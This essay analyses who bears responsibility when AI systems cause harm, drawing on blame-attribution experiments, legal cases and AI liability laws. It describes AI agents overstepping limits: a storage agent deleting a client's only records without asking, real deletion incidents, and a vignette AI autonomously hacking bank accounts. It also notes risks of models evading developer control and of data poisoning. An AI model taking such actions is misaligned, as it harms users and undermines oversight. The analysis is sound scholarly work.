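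Some biologists think the main discovery has yet to be made. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which one of them argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Mestre said he would stop using Claude.

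## Whether calling AI an agent changes whom people blame and what they worry about

Anthropic gave much of the credit to a machine when it announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system. Critics of the agent view worry that companies can shift blame to AI in the same way. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, describes how Stanford Medical Center distributed COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, who were working on the front lines, received doses, while some administrators and remote workers were included. The hospital's leaders apologized and blamed "very complex algorithms". Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", though some also carried signs that read "We don't trust them".

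*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that companies could evade blame for a failure by attributing it to their AI "agent". Another common complaint is that talk of powerful AI agents distracts from harm AI is already doing. Both claims are about how people react to language, so researchers can test them.

A fair test of whether calling AI an agent changes whom people blame must vary the wording while keeping the events the same. Suppose a bookkeeping firm's storage program deletes a client's folder. The firm could tell the client "our storage agent decided to delete your folder" or "we deleted your folder while using a storage program". Both sentences describe the same event, so if the client blames the firm less after reading the first, the difference is due to the wording. If the firm had instead picked out the folder itself and ordered the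 program to delete it, the client would probably blame the firm more, but because of what the firm did rather than how it described the event.

### A portrait with many makers

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, an AI-generated portrait, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. Christie's advertised the picture as "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the portrait, and none to Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old whose published code Obvious had apparently reused with few changes.

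Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, turned the sale into a short story and asked people how responsible each party was for the outcome. The parties were the AI, the artist who trained it, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work the AI learned from. Some participants read that the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and others read that it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

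In the first study, everyone read the same description of the AI and then rated how humanlike it seemed. Participants whose ratings were above the median gave the AI more responsibility (4.75 on average, against 3.03 for the others). But they also gave more to the technologist and the crowd, and about the same to the artist. This goes against the simplest version of the criticism, that seeing a machine as humanlike shifts responsibility from people to the machine. The result is only a correlation, and some participants may tend to give high ratings, though they should then have rated the artist higher too.

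In the second study, Epstein and colleagues described the AI to some participants as a tool that an artist used, and to others as an AI artist that acted for itself. The agent description raised the responsibility participants gave to the AI and the technologist, and lowered the human artist's. The crowd's share changed so little that chance could explain it. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, the agent description again favored the technologist over the artist in awards, but favored the artist over the technologist in fines, with no clear difference for the crowd.

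So the agent description moved responsibility from one person to another. Its effect on an AI company today is less clear, because a company like OpenAI both designs the learning algorithm, as the technologist did, and trains the model, as the artist did. One effect would raise the company's rating and the other would lower it. Epstein and colleagues also point out that their agent version not only used different words but also described an AI that did more on its own, and readers may have been responding to that.

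Joo's results are more favorable to the critics. In her first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They then divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received about 8% on average. When people saw more mind in the AI, they gave it a larger share. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind went with about four percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about three fewer for the company. The programmer's share did not clearly change.

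Because the shares had to add up to 100%, any blame assigned to the AI reduced someone else's share. Joo dropped that rule in a later experiment, in which one version of the story gave the AI a dog, a taste for coffee and a favorite film. She concluded that perceiving a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it. But a company explaining an accident is more likely to write "the agent made an error" than to describe its software in such personal detail.

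### Changing only the words

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tests whether describing an AI as an agent changes whom people hold responsible. In the story, a chatbot called Dr. A.I. gives dangerous advice about treating a cold, several people go to the hospital, and one dies. One version says that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The other says that the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." and more often makes the company the subject of the sentence. The 122 students in the final sample rated everyone's responsibility from 1 to 100.

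On average, the students rated the company's responsibility at 72.1 when the AI sounded like an agent and 69.3 when it sounded like an instrument, a small difference in the opposite direction from the critics' prediction. They rated the AI's responsibility at about 49 or 50 either way. Because the ratings clustered at a few values such as 0, 50 and 100, averages summarize them poorly, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI. In that analysis, agent wording lowered the company's responsibility.

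But the details don't fit a simple transfer of blame from the company to the AI. Agent wording led only students with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible, but it reduced the company's perceived responsibility more among students with a lot of experience. If students had been shifting blame, both changes should have appeared in the same students. Both versions also ended with the victims' families preparing to sue the company, which reminded every reader whom to hold responsible.

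*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and cleaner test, with 815 people in the United States. Each person read seven or eight pages of articles, most of which the researchers had edited into two versions that differed only in their language. One version of an article about language models says nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other says nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other participants read matching articles about the recommendation systems that companies such as Netflix use.

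Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various accidents. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the place closed. Participants also rated their agreement with statements such as that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Hou and colleagues calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the results fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including all three responsibility rankings and the fear of losing control. The evidence was inconclusive on the other measure, which asked whether AI will match human teachers.

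Hou and colleagues gave 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward, these readers had a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society and trusted safety tests less. Reading can therefore change some opinions in one session, but the readers' rankings of users and developers hardly changed.

This is the best evidence that wording alone matters little, but it has gaps. For language models alone, the results on the AI's responsibility, the user's responsibility and loss of control were inconclusive. The edited articles were also general explanations of the technology, so the results don't show whether rewording an account of a particular accident, as a company's press office might, changes whom people blame. The small study of Dr. A.I. is more relevant to that question, and its results are mixed.

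### Changing what the system did

People react much more strongly when the facts change. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies about an AI and a man named Henry Brown. In the basic story, Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated how much each had caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

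| What happened | AI | Brown | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money, and the AI decides to hack (first study) | 80.4 | 42.2 | |
| The same, but Brown wants the money for a political campaign | 79.5 | 50.9 | |
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 62.2 | 82.0 | |
| Brown mentions his campaign, and the AI decides to get money and to hack | 78.1 | 48.0 | |
| The AI tells Brown to make money, and he decides to hack | 27.4 | 92.7 | |
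| Brown asks for money, the AI decides to hack, and the developer had skimped on safety tests | 73.3 | 38.1 | 81.8 |

When Brown chose the means, the order reversed, although the AI still carried out the hacking. The gap was even wider for blame, where Brown scored about 87 and the AI 47. These participants were judging who had decided to commit the crime, not falling for a figure of speech. They might have judged much the same way if one person had sent another to the bank. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) similarly found in *Who's to Blame?* that blame depended on who had broken a norm, not on whether the culprit was a person or a machine.

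Letting the AI choose its own goal as well made no detectable difference. People still gave Brown 48 points for causing a crime, even though he had only told a chatbot about his political plans. They also gave the AI fewer points than Brown for the same contribution. Brown got 42 or 51 points for a vague request for money, but the AI got only 27 for making the same request of Brown.

Carro and Lagnado's study with a developer bears most directly on whether companies escape blame. Participants rated the developer's responsibility at 81.8 when the AI chose to hack and 77.9 when Brown ordered it to. Greater autonomy in the AI therefore did not reduce the developer's responsibility, though it greatly reduced Brown's, from 85.7 to 38.1. The art study found a similar pattern, where describing the algorithm as an agent reduced the responsibility of the person using it but not of the person who had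 created it.

The developer in these stories had behaved badly, though. In one version it skimped on safety tests, and in the other it found the danger but released the system anyway to beat its competitors. A developer that had tested carefully might well have been blamed less, and a company on trial will try to show that it tested carefully.

Carro and Lagnado also report that adding the developer to the story lowered Brown's rating from 50.9 to 38.1 but did not significantly change the AI's. The drop is surprising because Brown looks worse in the new story, where he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Part of the drop may have occurred because the new story also removed the mention of his political campaign. In the first study, which didn't mention the campaign either, Brown scored 42.2, only about four points above his rating in the story with the developer.

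Their last study mostly changed how the AI was described, rather than the events. The new description divided the system into a language model, which planned the hacking, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. Brown's rating as a cause fell to 25. This comparison has the same problem with the missing campaign, but 25 is also well below 42.2. People seem to give some responsibility to every part they hear about, even software, so an engineer who lists a system's parts, as the artifact view recommends, may make the person who used it seem less responsible.

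### Credit for one's own words, blame for the data

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore cared whose work a model had learned from. In the scenario, a character called Robin publishes a blog post after only skimming it. Robin wrote the post by hand, generated it with a standard language model, or generated it with a model further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation.

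For the useful post, people in the US and Singapore gave Robin about 18 points more credit out of 100 for using the personalized model than for using the standard one. The difference was 14 points in the UK and 5 in China, where it could be due to chance. Where the comparison was possible, people gave Robin about as much credit for using the personalized model as for writing the post by hand. One Singaporean participant explained that the output came from Robin's own work and was "not statistically derived from the masses".

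Where the words came from mattered much less for blame. In three countries, people blamed Robin about equally for the harmful post whichever model Robin used. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalized one, but the difference was not significant after the researchers accounted for participants' experience and attitudes. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either model than for writing the post by hand. One American man said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," a reason that would apply to any of the models.

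These results give Lanier's view a little support, since people do seem to think that supplying the material earns credit. But Earp and colleagues asked only about Robin, not whether the "masses" behind the standard model deserved the credit that Robin lost by using it. In the art study, people could reward the crowd, but they ranked it last.

People who build AI sometimes use its origins as an excuse. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans analyzed millions of news articles and social media posts and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. (Evans is also one of Farrell's co-authors.) When discussing harms such as bias, the professionals most often blamed the data. One, Paul, said there was no such thing as bias in an AI, only bad data that people had given it. Another, Simon, said people kept building "bits on bits on bits on bits"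 until nobody understood or was accountable for the whole.

Blaming the data uses the artifact view to evade responsibility, just as critics say agent language does. "The data did it" is no better an answer to an injured customer than "the agent did it", because somebody at the company chose the data. Some of the professionals made this point themselves, including Manish, a developer, who said that his colleagues could not just close their eyes and say "data in, data out". Interviews can't measure how often the excuse works on the public, and nobody seems to have compared the two excuses in an experiment.

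### Whether doomsday stories crowd out other worries

The claim about attention became prominent in 2023, when *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The following week, a *Washington Post* article quoted critics who said that people concerned about existential risk obsess over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about how people assess risk in public debate, discusses both pieces. Some critics add that focusing on existential risk suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a future superintelligence than the biased systems they sell now.

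Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

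The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. Only the second experiment produced a result in the critics' favor: people who read the existential headlines rated immediate harms as mattering less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That difference fell just short of significance once adjusted for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Whichever headlines they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

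So the distraction claim looks wrong about public worry, at least in the short run, but it could still be right about money and time. A participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a foundation that spends $10 million on preventing an AI takeover can't spend that money on treating traumatized content moderators. Similarly, a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. To test this version of the claim, researchers would have to track grants, hearings and newspaper space over several years and work out which issues they would otherwise have gone to.

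Anthis and colleagues suggest that warnings can also backfire. As a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" spreads, the call for regulation may drop out, leaving a claim that excites investors. They mention Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of slowing AI down, with a critical role in the decision to start the company. If that is true, a few readers who took the wrong lesson from the warnings mattered more than the average opinion of thousands, and a survey experiment would almost certainly miss them.

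### From short stories to courts and legislatures

Carro and Lagnado have good reason to think that ordinary people's judgments matter in court, because legal decisions about what caused a harm often rest on common sense. A judge or juror may therefore share the intuitions of a questionnaire respondent. But a juror hears from both sides' lawyers over days or weeks, discusses the case with the others, and must follow rules about who owed a duty to whom. Participants in these experiments read a page or so, answered alone, and had nothing to lose if they were wrong. Most lived in the US or the UK.

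The stories also gave participants facts that a real trial would have to establish. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that investigations had confirmed the hacking and that the AI had "ultimately decided, autonomously" to do it. After the PocketOS deletion, the OECD's entry differed from the company founder's account on facts of this kind.

Language may have its largest effect at that earlier stage, when people decide what to investigate. If the bookkeeping firm reports that "the agent decided to delete the folder", an investigator may never ask for the raters' instructions. Researchers could test this by giving mock investigators one of two accounts of an accident and letting them request a limited number of documents. None of these experiments tested this, because participants couldn't request anything.

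Predicting what legislators will do is even harder, because they hear about AI for years from lobbyists, victims and voters. Hou and colleagues warn that an effect too small to detect after one reading could build up with repetition. Much of the evidence is also getting old. Epstein and colleagues published their study two years before ChatGPT appeared, and Hoes and Gilardi finished theirs in June 2024, before many people had used an AI system that could spend their money or delete their files.

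## Who answers for harm under each view

Survey respondents can nearly always name somebody to blame, but that person may not deserve it, and the victim may never be compensated. People who take the agent view will worry that nobody controlled the machine well enough to be at fault, while those who take the artifact view will worry that hundreds of people each had a little control and no one can tell whose mistake mattered.

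### Too little control, or too many people

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody seems to have had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people normally divide responsibility for machines. A manual describes how a machine will behave, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

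Matthias thinks that machines which learn during use break this arrangement. In one of his examples, an elevator adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower, then leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody programmed the elevator to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

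The storage system differs from this elevator because developers usually fix a language model's weights before release, so they can test the same weights that customers will use, though the system's memory and surroundings still vary. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without adequate warnings, which is a broad concession. After the accidents with Replit's agent and at PocketOS, any developer could predict that an agent with permission to delete would sometimes delete the wrong thing, even though none could have predicted the loss of this particular folder. Courts in negligence cases generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not its exact details.

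The *problem of many hands* is nearly the reverse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the term to computers in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates her analysis. She found the problem at four levels. No single person in a company makes every decision about a program, separate teams write its parts, the program depends on other programs, and all of them depend on hardware. Machine learning adds more people, because one group may choose the data, another the training method, and another the test used to pick the best version. A small company may then build its product on a large company's model, which has the same problem. In the storage case, every party could truthfully tell the client that somebody else might have prevented the loss.

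An investigator needs records when twenty people could have prevented a harm, but better records won't identify a culprit if nobody could have. In that case, lawmakers can only restrict the machine or make somebody pay who wasn't at fault. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused models as a technical challenge that people can overcome.

Nissenbaum also described how programmers excuse errors as "bugs", which everyone accepts as inevitable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. A developer whose program for spotting skin cancer is right 94% of the time can say that it expected errors in the other 6% of cases. But a developer who uses this excuse can't easily claim a responsibility gap as well. If the storage system's developer expects one deletion in a thousand to be a mistake, and its customers' systems make ten million deletions a month, it expects 10,000 mistakes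 a month. It can set money aside for them, and it can't say that nobody foresaw them.

### The person at the controls

Even when many people contributed to an accident, the public often blames whoever touched the machine last. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, but this protects the system at the operator's expense.

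One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

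Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made it worse, but the plant's managers had tolerated trouble from the clogged pipe for weeks rather than shut down the reactor, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Elish also points to the designers of the control room, who had left the operators to make decisions with wrong information.

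Her argument applies to human approval, a popular safety measure. Suppose the bookkeeping firm lets the storage system only propose deletions, and has an employee approve them. Approval protects the client only if the employee has enough time and information to recognize a harmful deletion. If he has an hour a day for 200 proposals, he gets 18 seconds for each, and his screen shows only a folder's name, size and age. He will probably approve the deletion of the client's folder too. The firm and the developer can then cite his approval, although he had little more chance of spotting the danger than the operators had of seeing the water level.

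### Whether the system itself could be responsible

Someone who thinks of the storage system as an agent might want to blame the system. List and Pettit set three conditions for holding an agent responsible:

1. It faces a choice that matters morally, in which it could do something good or bad.
2. It has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge its options.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

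Dai accepts that a language model might meet the conditions about choice and judgment, but argues that for many harms it fails the condition about control, because it only writes text. A model does control which text it writes, but that makes it responsible at most for single pieces of text, not for a pattern of harm that emerges across millions of them. Dai adds that retraining a model is a poor substitute for a penalty, because developers still have to decide what the model should have done.

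Dai wrote this in April 2024, and AI systems' access to tools has since weakened the argument about control. Nissenbaum once compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, but unlike a bullet, the storage system could have decided to compress the files instead. The Claude agent that ran Anthropic's office shop set prices and ordered stock. People can overrule these systems or take away their access, but they can do the same to employees.

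Judgment now looks like the more doubtful condition. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the shop agent repeatedly failed to notice people exploiting its prices. When someone told it that it was a computer program and couldn't deliver products in person, it tried to contact the company's security team. A person that confused might well have an excuse. The storage system is a harder case. It didn't know the folder held the only copies, but it could have looked inside or asked, and most managers would blame an employee who did neither.

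Dai's point about patterns holds up better. One storage system may control what happens to one folder, but no system decided that thousands of firms' systems would delete folders without asking. Dai would explain this pattern by looking at how people's judgments turned into a rule. A rater who prefers a finished job to a question is judging one example. Training turns many such preferences into a general policy, which the same raters might have rejected if asked. Raters and customers also never agreed to a procedure for deciding how AI systems should behave, whereas people who lose an election can accept the result because they accepted the procedure beforehand.

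This is why Dai wants people to judge AI as the outcome of political processes. That view is a good reason to give people a say before anything goes wrong, but it is less helpful afterward. A city's decision to postpone bridge repairs is also the outcome of a political process, but someone injured on the bridge still needs a party to sue.

### Groups that can answer for themselves

The city can answer for the bridge because it is an organized group. List and Pettit hold that such a group can be an agent and bear responsibility, provided it has some way to form judgments and act on them. An AI developer has a board, a budget and safety reviews, and it can change its conduct after a penalty. Contributors have no such organization. A man who posted about old folders in 2014 and a woman who did so in 2019 never decided anything together.

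English law was slow to treat companies this way. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against it failed in 1990 because the law required proof that a senior individual was personally guilty. In 2007 Parliament changed the rule so that a court can convict a company for the way its senior managers organize its work.

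Under a rule like that, the involvement of many people is a much weaker defense. The storage system's developer could be at fault because nobody had the job of checking the grading rules, even if every engineer did her own job reasonably well.

### A theorem about running out of blame

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a proof that above a certain level of AI autonomy, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can be legitimate. They treat responsibility as a set of shares and impose four rules:

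1. Only those who causally affected an outcome can have a share of it.
2. Nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one share must be more than trivial.
4. The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI systems keep reacting to one another. Suppose an employee sets a savings target, the storage system acts on it, and the employee adjusts the target after seeing the bill. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure the system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers. One is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how much of its picture of the world the supervisor can't infer. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, its autonomy *A* is 0.72. (With several AI systems in the loop, *A* is the lowest of their scores.)

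They argue that nobody in the loop, including the AI, can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, which here is 0.28. A loop with *n* members can therefore carry at most *n*(1 − *A*) of the responsibility. For the employee and the storage system that comes to 0.56, so 44% of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In general, the shares cannot add up to 1 if

*A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

The limit for a loop of three is about 0.67. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three examples with invented figures. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a financial trading system 0.621, both in loops of three, and a system that helps government officials has no loop. None of them exceeds the limit until Tibebu and Shemtaga increase the trading system's autonomy. They also tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, which confirms that their code matches their formulas but provides no evidence about real companies.

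The rule about foresight is hard to accept. If a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing somebody on the way home, and does, the rule limits his share of responsibility to 1%. Most of the blame would belong to nobody, although no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their limit only by assuming that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1. The proof also gives too little support for the step from unpredictable actions to unforeseeable outcomes. The employee may not know which folders the system will delete next month but still be almost certain that it will delete something useful.

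The proof also assumes that only members of the loop can affect the outcomes it considers, so it gives everyone outside the loop, including the developer, a share of zero. But a developer who retrains the storage system changes how it reacts inside the loop, and so affects what happens there.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if causing an outcome together is enough to make a group responsible for it. They associate that idea with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, but Western courts use something similar whenever they hold a company liable. Many courts also apply *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers, leaving them to work out their shares among themselves. The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants each person to pay only for what that person could foresee, but it doesn't prevent a court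 from awarding the client compensation.

### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after traveling or booking. Air Canada employees later said the airline didn't allow this.

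*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) quotes the central passage of the decision. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's small claims tribunal took this to mean "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The well-known claim that the chatbot was responsible for itself is therefore the tribunal's reading of the defense, not the airline's own words. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website. It awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

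The tribunal reasoned as someone with the artifact view would, but the airline would probably have lost under the agent view too. If a human employee had given the same wrong answer, Air Canada would have been liable, because employers generally answer for what their employees do at work. The tribunal seems to have heard no evidence about who designed the chatbot, and it didn't need any because the customer had dealt only with the airline. The airline could then try to recover the money from a supplier. Holding the airline liable is a practical way around the problem of many hands, though small-claims decisions don't bind other courts.

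### Rules for developers and products

Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that an accountable party must answer to a *forum*, such as a court or regulator, which can question it and impose consequences. Laws and proposals about AI differ in who must answer, to which forum, and in the view of AI they assume.

| Law or proposal | Who answers | To whom | View it assumes |
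|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Large AI developers | The state | Agent view of the danger, with companies accountable |
| Revised EU product liability rules | Manufacturers and some others in the supply chain | Injured people | Artifact view |
| Laws denying AI legal personhood | People and companies | Courts | Artifact view |
| Identities that link agents to people | The person behind each agent | Courts and regulators | Either |
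| Companies run by AI | The company, and sometimes its owner | Anyone it harms | Agent view |

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws base their strictest duties on the type of developer rather than each AI system's intended use. This approach suits agents, whose risks depend on the tools and permissions they receive after release, but it could miss a dangerous agent from a small company.

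SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It allows only 72 hours for reporting and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

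The catastrophic risks in SB 53 include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model doing something, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. Carlsmith would recognize these dangers, but the law places every duty on a company. The threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A deleted folder falls far below that, and fines paid to a state would not replace the client's records.

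The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person must show that the system was defective but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can owe the full amount. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior stays liable for the harm that behavior causes. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet teaches itself to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child. Under the directive, the manufacturer couldn't avoid liability by saying that the robot had learned this by itself. But the directive wouldn't help the bookkeeping firm's client, because it excludes damage to data used for professional purposes.

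The EU's AI Act sets safety duties rather than rules for compensation, and it divides them among the companies that provide models, build systems and use those systems. Gardhouse and colleagues complain that the Act expects companies later in this supply chain to manage risks using information from earlier ones, and that this information may come too late or leave out too much. Outside companies that make the tools an agent uses, such as a program for managing cloud storage, often have no direct duties under the Act.

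Several American states have tried to stop people from shifting liability to AI. A 2024 Utah law prevents government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies, and would make their owners and users primarily responsible for harm. Such laws block the defense that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, but someone still has to decide which person pays. If the user always pays, the bookkeeping firm could end up shielding the developer from liability.

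### Names and money for AI agents

The agent view also has a many-hands problem, because it can be hard to tell which of many agents did the harm. Even people who want to hold humans liable may need to know this. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and works with agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, others insist that they followed instructions, and no company admits to running the one that approved the change.

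Arbel and colleagues propose two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity would connect every action by an AI to a person, much as banks must know who their customers are. *Thick* identity would identify separate agents with stable goals, so that the law could reward or punish the agents directly. They think thick identity will be necessary because agents will sometimes do harm without telling anyone, and punishing an owner who couldn't have known about the harm does little to prevent it. Their argument doesn't require AI to be conscious.

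One proposed solution is the *A-corp*, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and would act through a digital certificate that identifies it. An A-corp that had to pay damages would have less money for computing power, which its AI managers need to pursue almost any goal. The managers would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents that share their goals. A-corps that chose their managers badly would tend to run out of money.

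This could work for agents that plan far ahead, but the storage system's only goal is to reduce one bill. Damages paid from another account don't affect that goal. If the owner adds them to the bill, the system may become more careful, but the owner could have given it that better goal without a lawsuit. An A-corp with $5,000 also couldn't pay for $60,000 of lost records, and the proposal makes the human owner responsible only where she could reasonably have prevented the harm. Lawmakers would need to require insurance or minimum capital.

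The proposal also gives AI systems legal control of resources, which Carlsmith fears they will seek. Arbel and colleagues also start from instrumental convergence but are more hopeful, because an agent that wants resources has something to lose. Which of them is right may depend on how powerful the agent is, because the threat of a fine can restrain an agent only if it needs courts and banks to protect its money.

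### Whether contributors should ever pay

Lanier wants contributors to share the credit and the money when an AI output is valuable, but ordinary contributors should not share liability when an output does harm. The administrator who recommended clearing out old folders was writing for colleagues who could check what was in them. He didn't know that a model would learn from his post, and he couldn't have stopped it. Even a data attribution method that measured his influence perfectly would not show that he was at fault.

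Courts have protected publishers in simpler cases. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified with an encyclopedia. A US appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and that the ideas in it were not a product. The EU directive similarly does not count information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product.

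Earning royalties shouldn't make people who contribute training data liable for the harm a model does. Textbook authors earn royalties without being liable to everyone who misapplies their advice, and a contributor who could expect $6.80 a year would be foolish to accept unlimited liability in return. The case is different for someone who plants documents to make a model misbehave, because they intend the damage, and for a company that sells made-up examples as the tested work of engineers, because it has cheated its customer.

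Responsibility is harder to assign when paid data workers are involved. The cloud engineer whose grading rules left out backups made a mistake, and her name may be on the file. But the developer decided how much time she had, whether anyone checked her rules, and how heavily training relied on them. If she had to pay, other experts would try to keep their names off their work, and the next mistake would be harder to trace.

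### Who pays for the folder

Suppose the client spends $60,000 reconstructing its records. Its only contract is with the bookkeeping firm, which gave the system permission to delete and kept no backup. The client would sue the firm and probably win, without having to prove anything about the system's goals or training.

The firm would then seek payment from the developer, but it might have clicked "I agree" on terms limiting the developer's liability to one year's fees. Nissenbaum called this barrier ownership without liability. If the fees were $3,000 a year, the firm would bear the other $57,000, however bad the grading rules were. The client would have its money, but the developer would have little reason to change anything.

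A legislature could make such limits unenforceable when a developer has failed to test for a known danger. To apply that rule, a court would want results from the kind of test that people with the agent view recommend, showing whether the system deletes things it can't restore when doing so helps it meet a target. It would also want the records that people with the artifact view ask for, showing who wrote the grading rules and whether anyone checked them. If the developer had run no such test and nobody had checked the rules, the court might make the developer pay half, or $30,000. The firm would pay the other half for keeping no backup, and the administrators who wrote the forum posts would owe nothing.

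## Four hazards examined under both views

The two views are about equally useful for understanding the case of the client's folder, but less evenly matched on other hazards. When training data is sabotaged, a person is responsible. People could lose influence to AI systems even if every system does as it is told, and programmers do nothing wrong when they stop answering questions in public.

### A harmful means to an assigned end

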